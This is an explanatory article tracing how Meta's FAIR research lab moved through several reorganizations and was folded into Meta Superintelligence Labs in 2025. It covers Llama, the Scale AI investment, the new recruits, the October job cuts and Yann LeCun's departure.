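# How Meta's FAIR research lab became part of Meta Superintelligence Labs

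## FAIR before the reorganization, 2013 to May 2025

On 30 June 2025 Meta, the company that owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, put all of its artificial intelligence teams into one new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs (MSL), under Alexandr Wang, co-founder of the data company Scale AI. Among those teams was FAIR, the Fundamental AI Research lab, which Facebook had founded in 2013 to do long-term research and publish it openly. ("Superintelligence" means AI that surpasses people at nearly all intellectual tasks.)

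FAIR had already moved within the company three times before the 2025 reorganization, in 2018, 2022 and 2024. Meta and some of its former staff disagree about how much of its original freedom the lab still had by 2025, which partly determines how much it lost in the reorganization.

### An open research lab

Yann LeCun announced the lab in December 2013. He was a New York University professor who had developed the type of neural network that became standard for recognizing images. In his post, reprinted by Drobnis (2013) in *Facebook creating new Research Lab in Artificial Intelligence*, he wrote that the lab had the "ambitious, long-term goal" of bringing about major advances in AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, had approached LeCun with a blank check, according to Quartz, and went in person to NeurIPS, a leading academic AI conference, to recruit researchers.

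In a 2018 post for the lab's fifth anniversary, Facebook described FAIR's purpose as "open research for the benefit of all". FAIR's teams published papers early and often, and gave away code, data sets and software tools where they could. Meta (2023) counted putting exploratory research and open science "at the center" among the most important decisions it made in setting up the lab.

Researchers had a lot of say in what they worked on. One who left in 2021 told the reporter Sharon Goldman that you could "pitch a project to your manager and just do it", whether in robotics, computer vision or speech recognition. Goldman's *Meta’s AI research lab is ‘dying a slow death,’ some insiders say* (2025) is the fullest account of FAIR's decline. William Falcon, who did some of his doctoral research at FAIR in 2019, compared the work to a professor's, with far more computing power and better pay. In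 Meta's *Celebrating 10 years of FAIR* (2023), Joelle Pineau, who then led the lab, listed "the freedom to conduct exploratory research" among its main strengths and noted that hundreds of ideas fail for every one that works. Former employees' fond memories and a company's anniversary post are both likely to flatter the lab, but the two sides agree about this freedom, and they seldom agree about the later years.

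PyTorch, a software library for building and training neural networks, is probably the best example of what this arrangement could produce. A handful of FAIR researchers started building it on top of an older open-source library, Torch, and Facebook announced it at the beginning of 2017. By the end of 2018 it was the second-fastest-growing open-source project on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. Universities and other companies used it, and Facebook used it in its own products. FAIR's exploratory research in computer vision also reached products. Mask R-CNN, a method for picking out individual objects in an image, won a best-paper award in 2017 and then became groundwork for Facebook tools that describe photos to blind users and detect objectionable content.

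FAIR also worked on world models, which were further from any product. A world model predicts how a situation will change, including after an action, so a system with one can compare several courses of action before taking any. Facebook described a simple way a machine might acquire such a model. Researchers would train it to predict the next frames in video clips, and in learning to do this it would pick up background knowledge about how things behave, a bit as babies do by watching.

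LeCun was no longer FAIR's permanent manager after January 2018, when he became Facebook's chief AI scientist. Quartz reported that he kept control of FAIR's research direction while Jérôme Pesenti, a newcomer to the company, took over daily operations. Pesenti also took charge of the Applied Machine Learning group, which put AI into products, so one executive now oversaw both research and its application. LeCun said he was "quite happy" to hand over the management of more than a hundred researchers. Analytics India Magazine's *Why Did Facebook Shake Up Its AI Research Team?* gives a different account, in which Pesenti's post was a new one rather than LeCun's old one and FAIR's management had changed some months earlier. Press accounts nonetheless often describe LeCun as the head of FAIR throughout this period, and The Decoder wrote in 2022 that he would continue to head it.

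### Into Reality Labs, then alongside GenAI

In June 2022 Meta broke up its central AI organization (Meta, 2022). Pesenti had concluded that a central group made it hard to build AI deeply into products, so the teams working on recommendations, advertising and user protection moved to the product groups. FAIR joined the research arm of Reality Labs, Meta's virtual and augmented reality division. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, wrote that the lab's "mission and charter" would not change, and named Pineau, Antoine Bordes and LeCun as its leaders. Pesenti left the company.

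Goldman reports that the move prompted many FAIR researchers to leave, but gives no number. There is less evidence that Reality Labs interfered with the research. Zuckerberg later said that FAIR had run more or less separately inside the division and he did not think its leaders even went to Bosworth's staff meetings.

The arrival of ChatGPT in November 2022 changed FAIR's position much more. ChatGPT runs on a large language model (LLM), a model trained to predict text. Investors and engineers came to see Meta as far behind OpenAI, which made ChatGPT. FAIR supplied Meta's first response. In February 2023, *LLaMA* (Touvron, Lavril et al., 2023) presented four LLMs trained only on publicly available text, with between 7 and 65 billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts. The 13-billion-parameter version did better on most benchmarks than OpenAI's GPT-3, a model more than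 ten times its size, and could run on a single graphics chip.

Meta released these models to researchers with open weights, meaning that it published the trained parameters so that others could run and adapt the models. Open weights are narrower than open research because a company can publish the parameters but withhold its training data or methods. The licence may also restrict how people use the model.

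Within days of the Llama release, Zuckerberg announced a new product group for generative AI, which produces text, images or video. Ahmad Al-Dahle led the group, called GenAI, and reported to Chris Cox, the chief product officer. Axios' *Meta revamps AI unit to get generative tech into products* (2023) noted that researchers on longer-term work would stay outside the group and continue publishing. On paper, GenAI built products while FAIR did exploratory research.

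Llama soon moved from FAIR to Meta's product group, though sources disagree about when. Goldman credits FAIR with Llama 2, released in July 2023, and says a GenAI team under Manohar Paluri took over afterwards. But Kahn (2024), in *Mark Zuckerberg just escalated the war for AI talent*, credits Llama 2 to GenAI, and the title page of *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) gives the affiliation as "GenAI, Meta". Six of the 14 people who wrote the first Llama paper also worked on the second. Most likely, part of the original team moved into the product group with the model, in which case both groups contributed to Llama 2. Unlike the first Llama, Llama 2 was licensed for commercial use as well as research, and developers adopted it widely.

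Many of the others left Meta. By Goldman's account, more than half of the 14 original authors had gone within about six months of the first paper. Two of the departing Llama researchers founded Mistral AI, a French company that builds LLMs, and Armand Joulin, a research director at FAIR, went to Apple. Goldman, citing The Information, traces many of the exits to a fight over computing power with another Meta research team, which was building a rival model that the company later dropped. The exits don't fit well with the idea that research was losing out to products, because that fight was between two research teams and Mistral's founders kept working on LLMs.

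On 18 January 2024, Zuckerberg brought FAIR and the GenAI group together. Kahn described this as a merger into one group, comparable to Google's combination of Google Brain and DeepMind the year before. VentureBeat more cautiously described the change as bringing the two teams "closer together", and Zuckerberg said in an interview that he was placing them next to each other and did not expect it to feel very different. A former FAIR leader told Goldman that the change was a "blow".

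The formal change seems to have been smaller than "merger" implies, since FAIR kept its name and its own head. But Zuckerberg's aim for it was new. He wanted "full general intelligence" for the next generation of Meta's services, such as AI assistants. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a single system able to do most of the mental work a person can. Pesenti had dismissed the idea as "technobabble" when he ran Meta's AI. FAIR was also now closer to the product side of the company, and when it needed a new head in 2025, the chief product officer was one of the three people looking for one.

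### "Dying a slow death"

That search began because Pineau resigned in early April 2025. Over the following week Goldman, writing for Fortune, spoke to seven former Meta employees, including several from FAIR and some who were anonymous. One said the lab had been "dying a slow death", and others said much the same. They told her that since the 2024 consolidation Meta had steadily moved resources from open-ended research to products, and that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI teams. At least eight top researchers had left in the previous year.

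The seven had all left, and Goldman gives dates at Meta for four of them, none of whom appears to have been there after 2023. Their account of FAIR after the consolidation is therefore at least partly second-hand. The lab was also large, with around 1,000 employees compared with roughly 100 in early 2018, though the two counts may not cover the same kinds of staff. The claim about computing power is more specific and matters more, because researchers who can choose a project but can't get the machines to run it have little freedom. Meta would neither confirm nor deny the claim, saying that it does not comment on how it allocates computing.

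LeCun replied by email that "this is most definitely not the death of FAIR". He called it "more like a new beginning", and argued that having a separate GenAI group was good for the lab because it let FAIR return to long-term work. Pineau said there was still strong support for exploratory research and FAIR as a distinct organization, and that she was leaving because the time was right for her personally. Meta said its commitment was unchanged, but added that FAIR's long-term goals would "ultimately allow us to build our best products".

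LeCun's reply makes more sense given that he doubted systems built around LLMs would ever reach human-level intelligence. LLMs learn by predicting text, whereas LeCun wanted machines that learn how the world behaves, above all through world models, and use that knowledge to reason and plan. He called his goal advanced machine intelligence (AMI), meaning machines that understand the world and learn as efficiently as animals and humans do. He preferred the term to AGI, which he considers misleading, and used the same initials for the company he founded after leaving Meta. For someone with these views, losing Llama was no great loss. But it left FAIR pursuing a different approach to AI from its parent company's, in a year when Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion on AI infrastructure.

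Some former staff saw nothing wrong with the shift to products. Falcon called FAIR's best years a "honeymoon period" and the return to product building a "natural evolution". Erik Meijer, a former Meta engineer whose team the company laid off in 2022, said it would be "great if FAIR disappears". He thought companies that want fundamental research should fund universities without conditions and keep their own labs in close contact with product teams. Another former researcher thought the shift was part of an industry cycle and exploration would return, which is why companies keep such labs.

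### Llama 4 and a new head

Goldman's article appeared five days after Meta released Llama 4, which the GenAI group had built. Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025) introduced two open-weight models, Scout and Maverick, and previewed a much larger one, Behemoth, which was still in training. It advertised a score of 1417 for Maverick on LMArena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one.

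The score came from an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was customized to appeal to human voters. Neowin reported that when LMArena tested the unmodified Maverick, it ranked below rivals that were already months old. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) also found, in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the run-up to the release. These scores are noisy, so a company that tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to look better than it is, even if the variants are equally good. Several of the paper's authors work at Cohere, which competes with Meta. There is much less evidence for a more serious rumour, that Meta had trained the models on the test questions. Al-Dahle said it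 was "simply not true", according to ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*.

By June, people considered Llama 4 "a flop", according to *Meta's 'superintelligence' effort with Scale AI founder highlights its scramble* (Goldman, 2025). FAIR had played little part in Llama for well over a year, so the failure was not the lab's. On 27 May, in Meta's first reorganization after the release, Cox split the generative AI organization into a products team under Connor Hayes and an AGI Foundations unit under Al-Dahle and Amir Frenkel. AGI Foundations took charge of the Llama models. Axios' *Meta shuffles AI team to compete with OpenAI and Google* (2025) reported that FAIR stayed outside this structure and lost only one team, which worked on multimedia.

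Pineau had agreed to stay until May, and LeCun led the lab temporarily while Meta looked for her successor. In May, Meta gave the job to Robert Fergus, who had helped found FAIR with LeCun in 2013. He had led the lab for only weeks when Zuckerberg created MSL.

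## The creation of Meta Superintelligence Labs, June and July 2025

On 12 June 2025, about a month after Fergus took over FAIR, Meta announced it was investing $14.3 billion in Scale AI and hiring Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence. On 30 June, Zuckerberg put Wang, then 28, in charge of all of Meta's AI teams, including FAIR.

### The Scale AI deal

Scale supplied human labour for training AI. *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion* (O'Brien, 2025) describes how Scale's workers drew boxes around pedestrians and dogs in street photos so that self-driving cars could learn to recognize them. Once LLMs became a business, Scale also helped developers prepare fine-tuning data and test their models' performance. Its customers included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta. Wang started the company with Lucy Guo in 2016, when he was 19 and studying at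 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which he left without a degree.

Meta acquired 49% of Scale but did not gain control of it. In its *Form 10-Q* (2025), a quarterly filing with the US securities regulator, Meta described the shares as non-voting and stated that it had no significant influence over Scale's operations. It recorded $13.79 billion of the price as an investment in shares. Axios' *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake* (2025) put the total price at around $15 billion, but most accounts give $14.3 billion. Scale remained an independent company under an interim chief executive, Jason Droege, and Wang kept a seat on its board. A small group of Scale employees moved to Meta with him, and the two companies agreed to do more business together.

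The price implied that Scale was worth more than $29 billion. Meta was probably paying in large part to hire Wang, so that valuation is weak evidence of what the shares alone would have sold for.

Microsoft, Amazon and Google had all made similar deals, hiring the leaders of AI startups without buying the companies. Goldman notes that antitrust regulators find such deals harder to block than acquisitions. This may have mattered more to Meta than to most companies. According to Meta's filing, the trial in the US Federal Trade Commission's antitrust case against it had ended on 27 May, and the court had yet to rule. The commission wanted remedies that included making Meta give up Instagram and WhatsApp.

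### Zuckerberg's memo

Zuckerberg announced MSL in a memo to staff on 30 June, which Fortune (2025) published in full. He wrote that superintelligence was "coming into sight" and gave the new organization the aim of "personal superintelligence for everyone". A month later, in Meta's *Second Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), he said people would be able to direct such AI towards whatever they valued in their own lives. On the call, he also defined superintelligence as AI that surpasses human intelligence "in every way", a stricter standard than many people use.

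MSL was to be the "overall organization" for Meta's AI work. Zuckerberg listed its parts as "all of our foundations, product, and FAIR teams", along with a new lab, later called TBD Lab, for the next generation of models. The foundations and product teams were the two halves of the old generative AI organization, which Cox had split a month earlier. Zuckerberg had spent months meeting candidates for the new lab's small founding group, and wrote that he would also ask several people from Meta's existing AI teams to join.

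Meta would now develop models on two tracks. It would continue work on Llama 4.1 and 4.2, successors to the models that had disappointed in April, while the new lab started research on a different generation of models, which Zuckerberg wanted to reach the frontier "in the next year or so". He did not assign FAIR to either track.

Wang became Meta's first chief AI officer and the head of MSL. Zuckerberg called him "the most impressive founder of his generation" and cited Scale's part in developing most of the industry's leading models. Nat Friedman, a former chief executive of GitHub who had become an AI investor, joined to lead the division with Wang and oversee AI products and applied research. He had already spent a year on an advisory group at Meta. He was also a longtime investor in Scale (Goldman, 2025, *Mark Zuckerberg overhauled Meta's entire AI org*), so both of the division's leaders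 had ties to the company Meta had just invested in.

The memo also named eleven recruits. Seven had worked on OpenAI's recent models, and most of the others came from Google or Anthropic.

| Recruit | Came from | Work that Zuckerberg credited |
|---|---|---|
| Trapit Bansal | OpenAI | Training models to reason step by step; the "o-series" reasoning models |
| Shuchao Bi | OpenAI | GPT-4o's voice mode; the reasoning model o4-mini |
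| Huiwen Chang | OpenAI | GPT-4o's image generation; earlier image models at Google |
| Ji Lin | OpenAI | Several GPT and o-series models; the Operator agent |
| Joel Pobar | Anthropic | Running trained models efficiently; 11 earlier years at Meta |
| Jack Rae | Google DeepMind | Initial training of Gemini; reasoning in Gemini 2.5 |
| Hongyu Ren | OpenAI | GPT-4o and several o-series models |
| Johan Schalkwyk | Sesame, a voice AI startup | Technical lead for Maya, its voice assistant; earlier work at Google |
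| Pei Sun | Google DeepMind | Coding and reasoning in Gemini; earlier vision models for Waymo's self-driving cars |
| Jiahui Yu | OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini; earlier work on Gemini |
| Shengjia Zhao | OpenAI | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and o3; training data generated by AI |

Meta paid heavily for researchers. Fortune cites signing bonuses of up to $100 million, though that figure comes from Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which was losing researchers to Meta. Zuckerberg had also tried to buy companies, including Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and the AI search company Perplexity, but both attempts failed. According to VentureBeat, he said he had learned from the Llama 4 release that hundreds of thousands of chips are no use without the right team.

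Nearly all the recruits, whom Zuckerberg was hiring at great expense, specialized in LLMs or in the voice and image features of chatbots built on them. LeCun, Meta's own chief AI scientist, thought LLMs were inadequate. At a French technology conference in 2024, he said that they either can't understand the physical world, maintain persistent memory, reason or plan, or can do so only in a "very superficial, approximate way", O'Brien reports.

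### What the memo left open for FAIR

Zuckerberg mentioned FAIR once in the 2025 memo, in the list of teams. He did not name LeCun or Fergus, and he wrote nothing about what the lab should research, how much computing power it would get or whether it could go on publishing. He also didn't promise that the lab's mission and charter would stay the same, as Bosworth had when Meta moved FAIR into Reality Labs in 2022.

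The omission is not strong evidence that Zuckerberg planned to change FAIR's work. The memo was mainly about new leaders and recruits, and he would have had little reason to discuss FAIR if he meant to leave its work alone. Fergus had also written on LinkedIn in May that Meta's commitment to long-term AI research "remains unwavering". But he wrote that before Meta created MSL, and he did not run the new division.

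Meta's statements to investors on 30 July give a better idea of its priorities. Susan Li, the chief financial officer, said the company was recruiting for MSL "to accelerate our AI model development and product initiatives". She did not mention exploratory research. Zuckerberg promised people joining MSL "unparalleled compute", including a cluster of more than one gigawatt that Meta expected to bring online in 2026. Former employees had already complained that FAIR got less computing power than the generative AI groups, and nothing he said on the call suggested that this would improve.

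FAIR also now competed for staff with a new lab in its own division. The new lab had the chief executive's attention and could recruit from Meta's existing AI teams, so a FAIR researcher who wanted to train the largest models could move there without leaving the company. Such moves could weaken FAIR even if nobody changed its research programme.

### Zhao becomes chief scientist

On 25 July Zuckerberg announced that Shengjia Zhao, one of the eleven recruits, would be chief scientist. Zhao had joined OpenAI in 2022. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT and reasoning model expert becomes Chief Scientist at Meta’s Superintelligence Labs*, he helped build ChatGPT's first training pipeline and the core training methods for GPT-4. He was also a key researcher on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Such models work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering, and Meta had not yet released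 one.

Zuckerberg wrote that Zhao had co-founded the new lab and been "our lead scientist from day one", and that Meta was now formalizing the role. *Meta says OpenAI hire is superintelligence group chief scientist* (Wagner, 2025) reports that the company had been looking for a chief scientist for months. If so, Zhao may have been doing the job informally while Meta considered other people.

Meta needed a scientist in that position because Wang, who knew the data business and had run a large startup, had no research record, and Friedman's background was in software and investment. Goldman had warned on the day of the memo that Meta's researchers, many of whom had already left, might object to the choice of someone who was not a computer scientist. Zhao could decide which training methods to pursue and judge the results. He also had credibility with the other recruits, several of whom had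 worked on the same OpenAI models.

Zhao called himself chief scientist of Meta Superintelligence Labs, which taken literally would include FAIR, but Zuckerberg described a narrower job. In his announcement, as quoted in Reuters' *Meta names ChatGPT co-creator as chief scientist of Superintelligence Lab* (2025), Zuckerberg gave Zhao the job of setting the research agenda "for our new lab". On the July investor call, he called Zhao chief scientist "for the new effort". The appointment therefore did not, on its face, give Zhao control over FAIR's research.

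### LeCun's reply

LeCun responded publicly that his role at FAIR was unchanged. Wagner reported that LeCun would stay on as FAIR's chief scientist, citing a person familiar with the matter.

When Wang became chief AI officer, LeCun said he was still Meta's chief AI scientist, according to Quartz. He said he did not want to run the superintelligence effort because he disliked management and was "much better at scientific leadership". This was consistent with his handing over FAIR's daily operations in 2018. He also wrote that superintelligence had "always been FAIR's long-term goal", and his own.

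That last claim conflicts with Goldman, who wrote in June that FAIR had never claimed to be pursuing superintelligence. LeCun's earlier remarks partly support the claim. At the 2024 conference he had spoken of a path to human-level AI systems "or perhaps even superhuman", and on 11 June 2025, before the memo, he said his team's plan had always been to reach human intelligence and go beyond it. FAIR already had this ambition, though the word "superintelligence" may have been new to the lab. LeCun could accept Zuckerberg's goal without accepting that larger language models were the way to reach it.

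### Whether FAIR was inside MSL

Some coverage of Zhao's appointment gave the impression that FAIR was outside the new division. VentureBeat described MSL as newly created and then wrote that FAIR would "remain separate from the new lab". Readers would naturally take "the new lab" to mean MSL. The article also said LeCun led FAIR, although Fergus was running it.

The confusion comes from using "lab" for two different things. In the memo, MSL is the whole organization, and the new lab is one group within it. FAIR was inside MSL but separate from that group. On 30 July, five days after announcing Zhao's appointment, Zuckerberg also told investors that MSL "includes" the FAIR teams as well as a new lab. Meta's four-group structure, adopted in August, also placed FAIR inside MSL.

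LeCun's reporting line is further evidence. He had reported to Cox, the chief product officer, but reported to Wang after the restructuring, according to SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun’s exit highlights tensions in Meta’s shifting AI strategy* (2025). Sources disagree on whether Zhao reported to Wang, as Wagner says, or to Zuckerberg, as The Decoder says. Wagner is probably right, since Zuckerberg wrote only that Zhao would be "working directly with me and Alex", which describes collaboration and could easily have led to The Decoder's account.

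By the end of July Meta thus had two chief scientists in one division:

| | Shengjia Zhao | Yann LeCun |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Chief scientist of MSL | Chief AI scientist of Meta and chief scientist of FAIR |
| Joined Meta | June 2025 | 2013 |
| Field | LLMs, especially training methods and reasoning | Neural networks for vision; world models |
| Responsibility | Research agenda of the new lab | Scientific leadership at FAIR, which Fergus managed |
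| Reported to | Wang, while also working directly with Zuckerberg | Wang, and before the reorganization Cox |

LeCun's reply was accurate but incomplete. He kept his title and his field of research, but his new manager, Wang, was also leading the effort to build the LLMs that LeCun thought would fall short. Research had not been independent of the business before, since LeCun had reported to Cox, a product executive. Now, however, Wang oversaw both FAIR and a rival research programme, and would have to weigh their competing claims.

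LeCun later questioned whether Wang was equipped to do this. In January 2026, after leaving Meta, he told the Financial Times that Wang had "no experience with research or how you practice research" (Ngo, 2026, *AI godfather Yann LeCun calls Meta billionaire AI chief Alexandr Wang ‘inexperienced’*). LeCun had his own company by then and was hardly neutral, but he also said that Wang learned fast and knew what he didn't know.

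## FAIR's new task, the job cuts and LeCun's departure, August to December 2025

Zuckerberg had put FAIR into MSL without explaining what it should do there. In a memo to staff on 19 August 2025, Wang divided MSL into four groups and gave FAIR the task of supplying ideas for the large models that TBD Lab was training. By the end of the year, Meta had cut jobs at FAIR, and LeCun had resigned to start his own company.

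### Four groups under Wang

"Superintelligence is coming," Wang wrote, and to take it seriously Meta had to organize around research, products and infrastructure. Business Insider published the memo in full, and ETCentric's *Meta Superintelligence Labs Continues to Restructure Groups* gives Bloomberg's outline of the new structure:

| Group | Leader | Task |
|---|---|---|
| TBD Lab (for "to be determined") | Alexandr Wang | Training Meta's LLMs, including Llama |
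| FAIR | Robert Fergus, with LeCun heading long-term research | Fundamental research, and ideas for TBD Lab's models |
| Products and Applied Research | Nat Friedman | Turning the other groups' technology into consumer and business products |
| MSL Infra | Aparna Ramani | The computing infrastructure that the other groups need |

Goldman (2025), in *Meta wants to speed its race to ‘superintelligence’*, reports that the four leaders all answered to Wang. She names Zhao, not Wang, as the leader of the research team. The two accounts are compatible if Wang managed TBD Lab and Zhao directed its science, which is roughly the job Zuckerberg had described in July. Meta did not respond when Fortune asked it to confirm the memo.

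Wang reported to Zuckerberg. *Zuckerberg’s AI hires disrupt Meta with swift exits and threats to leave* describes this as cutting Cox, the chief product officer, out of generative AI, though Meta said Cox "remains heavily involved" in its wider AI work. FAIR's leaders therefore had a shorter route to the chief executive than when LeCun reported to Cox, but they shared Wang with many others. Mann and Huang, in *Meta Superintelligence Labs*, counted nearly 30 leaders and researchers who reported directly to him in January 2026.

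The memo also ended AGI Foundations, the Llama unit that Cox had created twelve weeks earlier. Wang moved its staff into other groups, and Al-Dahle, one of its two heads, did not get a group to run. A person familiar with the August changes told Bloomberg that nobody lost a job in them, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Splits AI Group into Four Teams to “Accelerate” Push Toward Superintelligence*. But Meta paused most hiring across MSL around the same time, and one person said it was considering cuts.

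### What Wang asked of FAIR

The Verge's *What’s really happening with the hires at Meta Superintelligence Labs* quotes Wang as writing that FAIR would become "an innovation engine for MSL". He aimed to "integrate and scale many of the research ideas and projects from FAIR" into TBD Lab's larger training runs. A training run is the computation that produces a model, and the largest ones occupy enormous numbers of chips for weeks or months. For example, a FAIR team might find a better way to teach models to reason and show that it works on a small model. TBD Lab could then test the method at a larger scale and, if it still helped, use it in Meta's next big model.

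This differs in several ways from advanced machine intelligence (AMI), the long-term goal LeCun had set for FAIR.

FAIR's researchers had traditionally proposed their own projects, within a direction that LeCun set. In the passage about FAIR, Wang did not end this practice, but he gave TBD Lab, the group conducting the runs, most of the control over which ideas to scale up. If FAIR was as short of computing power as former staff said, that control mattered a great deal. A researcher who wanted an idea tried on a large model now had good reason to work on whatever TBD Lab needed.

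The time horizon is also much shorter. Fortune (2025) reports that LeCun has said world models may take about a decade to mature. Zuckerberg wanted TBD Lab's models to reach the frontier in about a year, so ideas that took several years longer would come too late to help train them.

The two goals also imply different measures of success. A machine that learned how objects move by watching video would be progress toward AMI even if Meta had no use for it. The natural test of FAIR as an innovation engine is whether its ideas improve Meta's own models. In Goldman's reading of the company, those models in turn had to improve Meta's products. Daniel Newman, an analyst she interviewed, liked Meta's prospects partly because it "isn't as dependent on the research end of its business".

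Wang's wording left FAIR some room, because he wrote of "many" projects, not all of them. LeCun also stayed in charge of long-term research. Some people at the lab may even have gained from the change, since FAIR researchers working on LLMs could now hope to see their methods tested with far more computing power than the lab had. The change suited LeCun's own research much less well, because he was trying to develop an alternative to the kind of model TBD Lab was building.

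FAIR was not the only group meant to do exploratory research. Wang wanted TBD Lab to look into new directions such as an "omni model", presumably one that handles text, images and sound together. Research on assistants, voice and media went to Friedman's product group.

### A new review before publication

The Information reported that Meta would also require FAIR's research to pass an additional review before publication. The story, *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir in Its AI Group*, was out by 2 October, when The Fly, a financial news service, summarized it.

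The claims come from unnamed people. Two described the new review to The Information, and six said some members of FAIR saw it as restricting their earlier freedom to share work outside Meta. Two said LeCun was so bothered by the changes that in September he mused to colleagues about quitting as FAIR's chief scientist. The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules* cites six people for the existence of the review, which makes it sound better supported than it was. Neither that article nor Sherwood News' *Tension emerges between Meta’s AI teams*, another summary of the story, includes a response from Meta.

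Still, the report is plausible. The Information also wrote that Meta had pushed FAIR to contribute more to products and spend less time sharing research externally, which can help competitors. The push toward products closely matches the August memo. Once FAIR's ideas were meant for TBD Lab's models, Meta had a stronger commercial reason to check them before its rivals could read them. If this was the motive, the review probably affected LLM research most, and work with no near-term use at Meta less.

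The extra review was a real change for people used to publishing early and often. heise online's *FAIR* described LeCun and his colleagues in Paris as having worked relatively undisturbed until then. How much the review restricted FAIR would depend on how many papers the reviewers held back or delayed.

According to The Decoder, LeCun considered resigning partly because Zhao was appointed chief scientist. Zhao reportedly got the title only after he had threatened to return to OpenAI and had even signed employment paperwork there, according to Sherwood News. If that is right, Zuckerberg may have created a second chief scientist mainly to keep a valuable recruit, without intending to demote LeCun, though it could easily have looked like a demotion.

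### The October job cuts

On 22 October Meta confirmed that it was cutting about 600 jobs in MSL, according to an Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando (2025). Axios' *Meta slashes jobs in its AI operations* (2025) had broken the news earlier that day, citing a memo from Wang. The cuts affected FAIR, product-related AI and AI infrastructure. Meta spared TBD Lab, which was still recruiting. Its latest hires included Ananya Kumar, a research scientist from OpenAI, and Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI startup Thinking Machines.

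MSL had just under 3,000 employees after the cuts, according to *Meta cuts 600 AI roles months after reports of $100M+ offers* (Buntz, 2025). That implies around 3,500 beforehand, so Meta cut roughly one job in six. At least 318 of the eliminated jobs were at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park, California. The people affected lost access to internal systems immediately but remained employees until 21 November. Meta offered them 16 weeks of severance pay, plus two weeks for each year of service.

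The figure of 600 is a poor estimate of how many people Meta lost, because some of those cut may have taken other jobs at the company. Wang encouraged them to apply and expected most to find one, writing that "we need their skills in other parts of the company". The distinction matters less for FAIR, since a researcher who moved to another part of Meta would no longer be doing the lab's research.

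Wang explained the cuts by writing that with a smaller team, "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and each person would have more responsibility. Two people with knowledge of the matter said in The New York Times' *Meta plans to cut 600 jobs at AI superintelligence labs* that Meta had built up its AI teams too quickly over three years and wanted to develop products faster. Axios reported that Zuckerberg had become concerned some months earlier that the older AI teams weren't producing the breakthroughs he needed.

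Wang wrote that the cuts did not signal "any decrease in investment", according to SlashGear's *Meta Is Slashing Hundreds Of AI Jobs*, and the hiring at TBD Lab supports this. But Meta was choosing between groups, shrinking FAIR while adding researchers to TBD Lab, which FAIR was supposed to serve. Wang's argument about decisions also seems stronger for product teams, which have to agree on what to ship, than for a research lab where small groups can pursue separate projects.

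### How many of the 600 came from FAIR

The cuts affected FAIR and other AI divisions, though some reports gave the impression that they were all at FAIR. Neowin's *Meta cuts 600 AI jobs from FAIR and other AI divisions* wrongly states in its opening that Meta was laying off about 600 employees from the lab, but its headline and next paragraph indicate otherwise. FAIR had around 1,000 employees in the spring, so a cut of that size would have removed more than half of them. At least one of the people dismissed, a new graduate whose post SlashGear reproduces, had worked on the Meta AI assistant.

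FAIR's share of the cuts is not publicly known, and press accounts conflict. SlashGear, citing The New York Times, says that most of the cuts were in FAIR, but the Times article names FAIR and the product division without dividing the total between them. The Wall Street Journal, according to AFP's *Meta to cut 600 jobs in artificial intelligence* (2025), described the cuts as aimed at products and infrastructure. Axios, citing Wang's memo, listed FAIR, products and infrastructure, which is the safest description.

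The best-known researcher to lose his job was Tian Yuandong, a research scientist director at FAIR. Longport's *Meta layoffs follow-up* reports that Meta also dismissed his team and that his posts afterwards showed some resentment. In an interview with the Chinese video channel Silicon Valley 101, broadcast on 12 November, Tian said that limited computing resources had caused conflicts inside Meta as LLMs became the industry's main focus. The Star's *Meta Platforms’ AI lay-offs triggered by resource competition, says ex-researcher* (2025) reports that he also questioned scaling laws, the observed patterns in how models improve as developers add data and computing power.

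Tian had just been laid off, so he had reason to be critical. But he had worked at FAIR until that autumn, whereas several of the former employees who complained about computing power in April had left years earlier. According to Buntz, people familiar with the matter also told CNBC that FAIR and the product teams had competed for computing resources. Together, these accounts make it fairly likely that the shortage was real, though none shows how much computing power FAIR had or lost.

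### LeCun leaves

The Financial Times first reported that LeCun planned to leave. Fortune relayed the story on 11 November, three weeks after the cuts, and wrote that he was already in early talks to raise money for a company working on world models. LeCun confirmed the news on 19 November in public posts and in a memo to colleagues, which Bloomberg obtained (*Meta AI Pioneer LeCun Announces Exit, Plans New Startup*, 2025).

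LeCun planned to stay at Meta until the end of the year. Smith (2025) called him the company's "then–chief AI scientist" in a Fortune photo caption on 19 December, but this is only weak evidence that he left early. He kept his professorship at New York University.

Channels TV (2025) wrote that LeCun had spent 12 years leading FAIR, but Fergus was managing the lab when LeCun, its founder and scientific leader, resigned.

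LeCun announced that he was leaving to create a company "to continue the Advanced Machine Intelligence research program", which he had pursued for several years with colleagues at FAIR, New York University and elsewhere. The company would try to build systems with the abilities he thought LLMs lacked. He expected uses in many industries, but exchange4media's *Yann LeCun to Exit Meta After 12-Year Tenure* notes that only some of these matched Meta's business interests, which is a reasonable argument for doing the work elsewhere. In a LinkedIn post that The Decoder's *Yann LeCun leaves Meta to launch new AI startup* describes, he called FAIR's influence "spectacular" and creating the lab his proudest non-technical achievement.

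LeCun spoke more bluntly after he left. He questioned Wang's research experience and blamed the upheaval at Meta on the dispute over Llama 4's benchmark scores. Zuckerberg "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved", LeCun said in an interview quoted in eWeek's *AI Godfather Slams Meta's $300M Bet on 29-Year-Old Boss*, and he predicted that more people would leave. The loss of confidence he described applies most directly to the group that built Llama 4, so it does not explain why Meta would cut jobs at FAIR.

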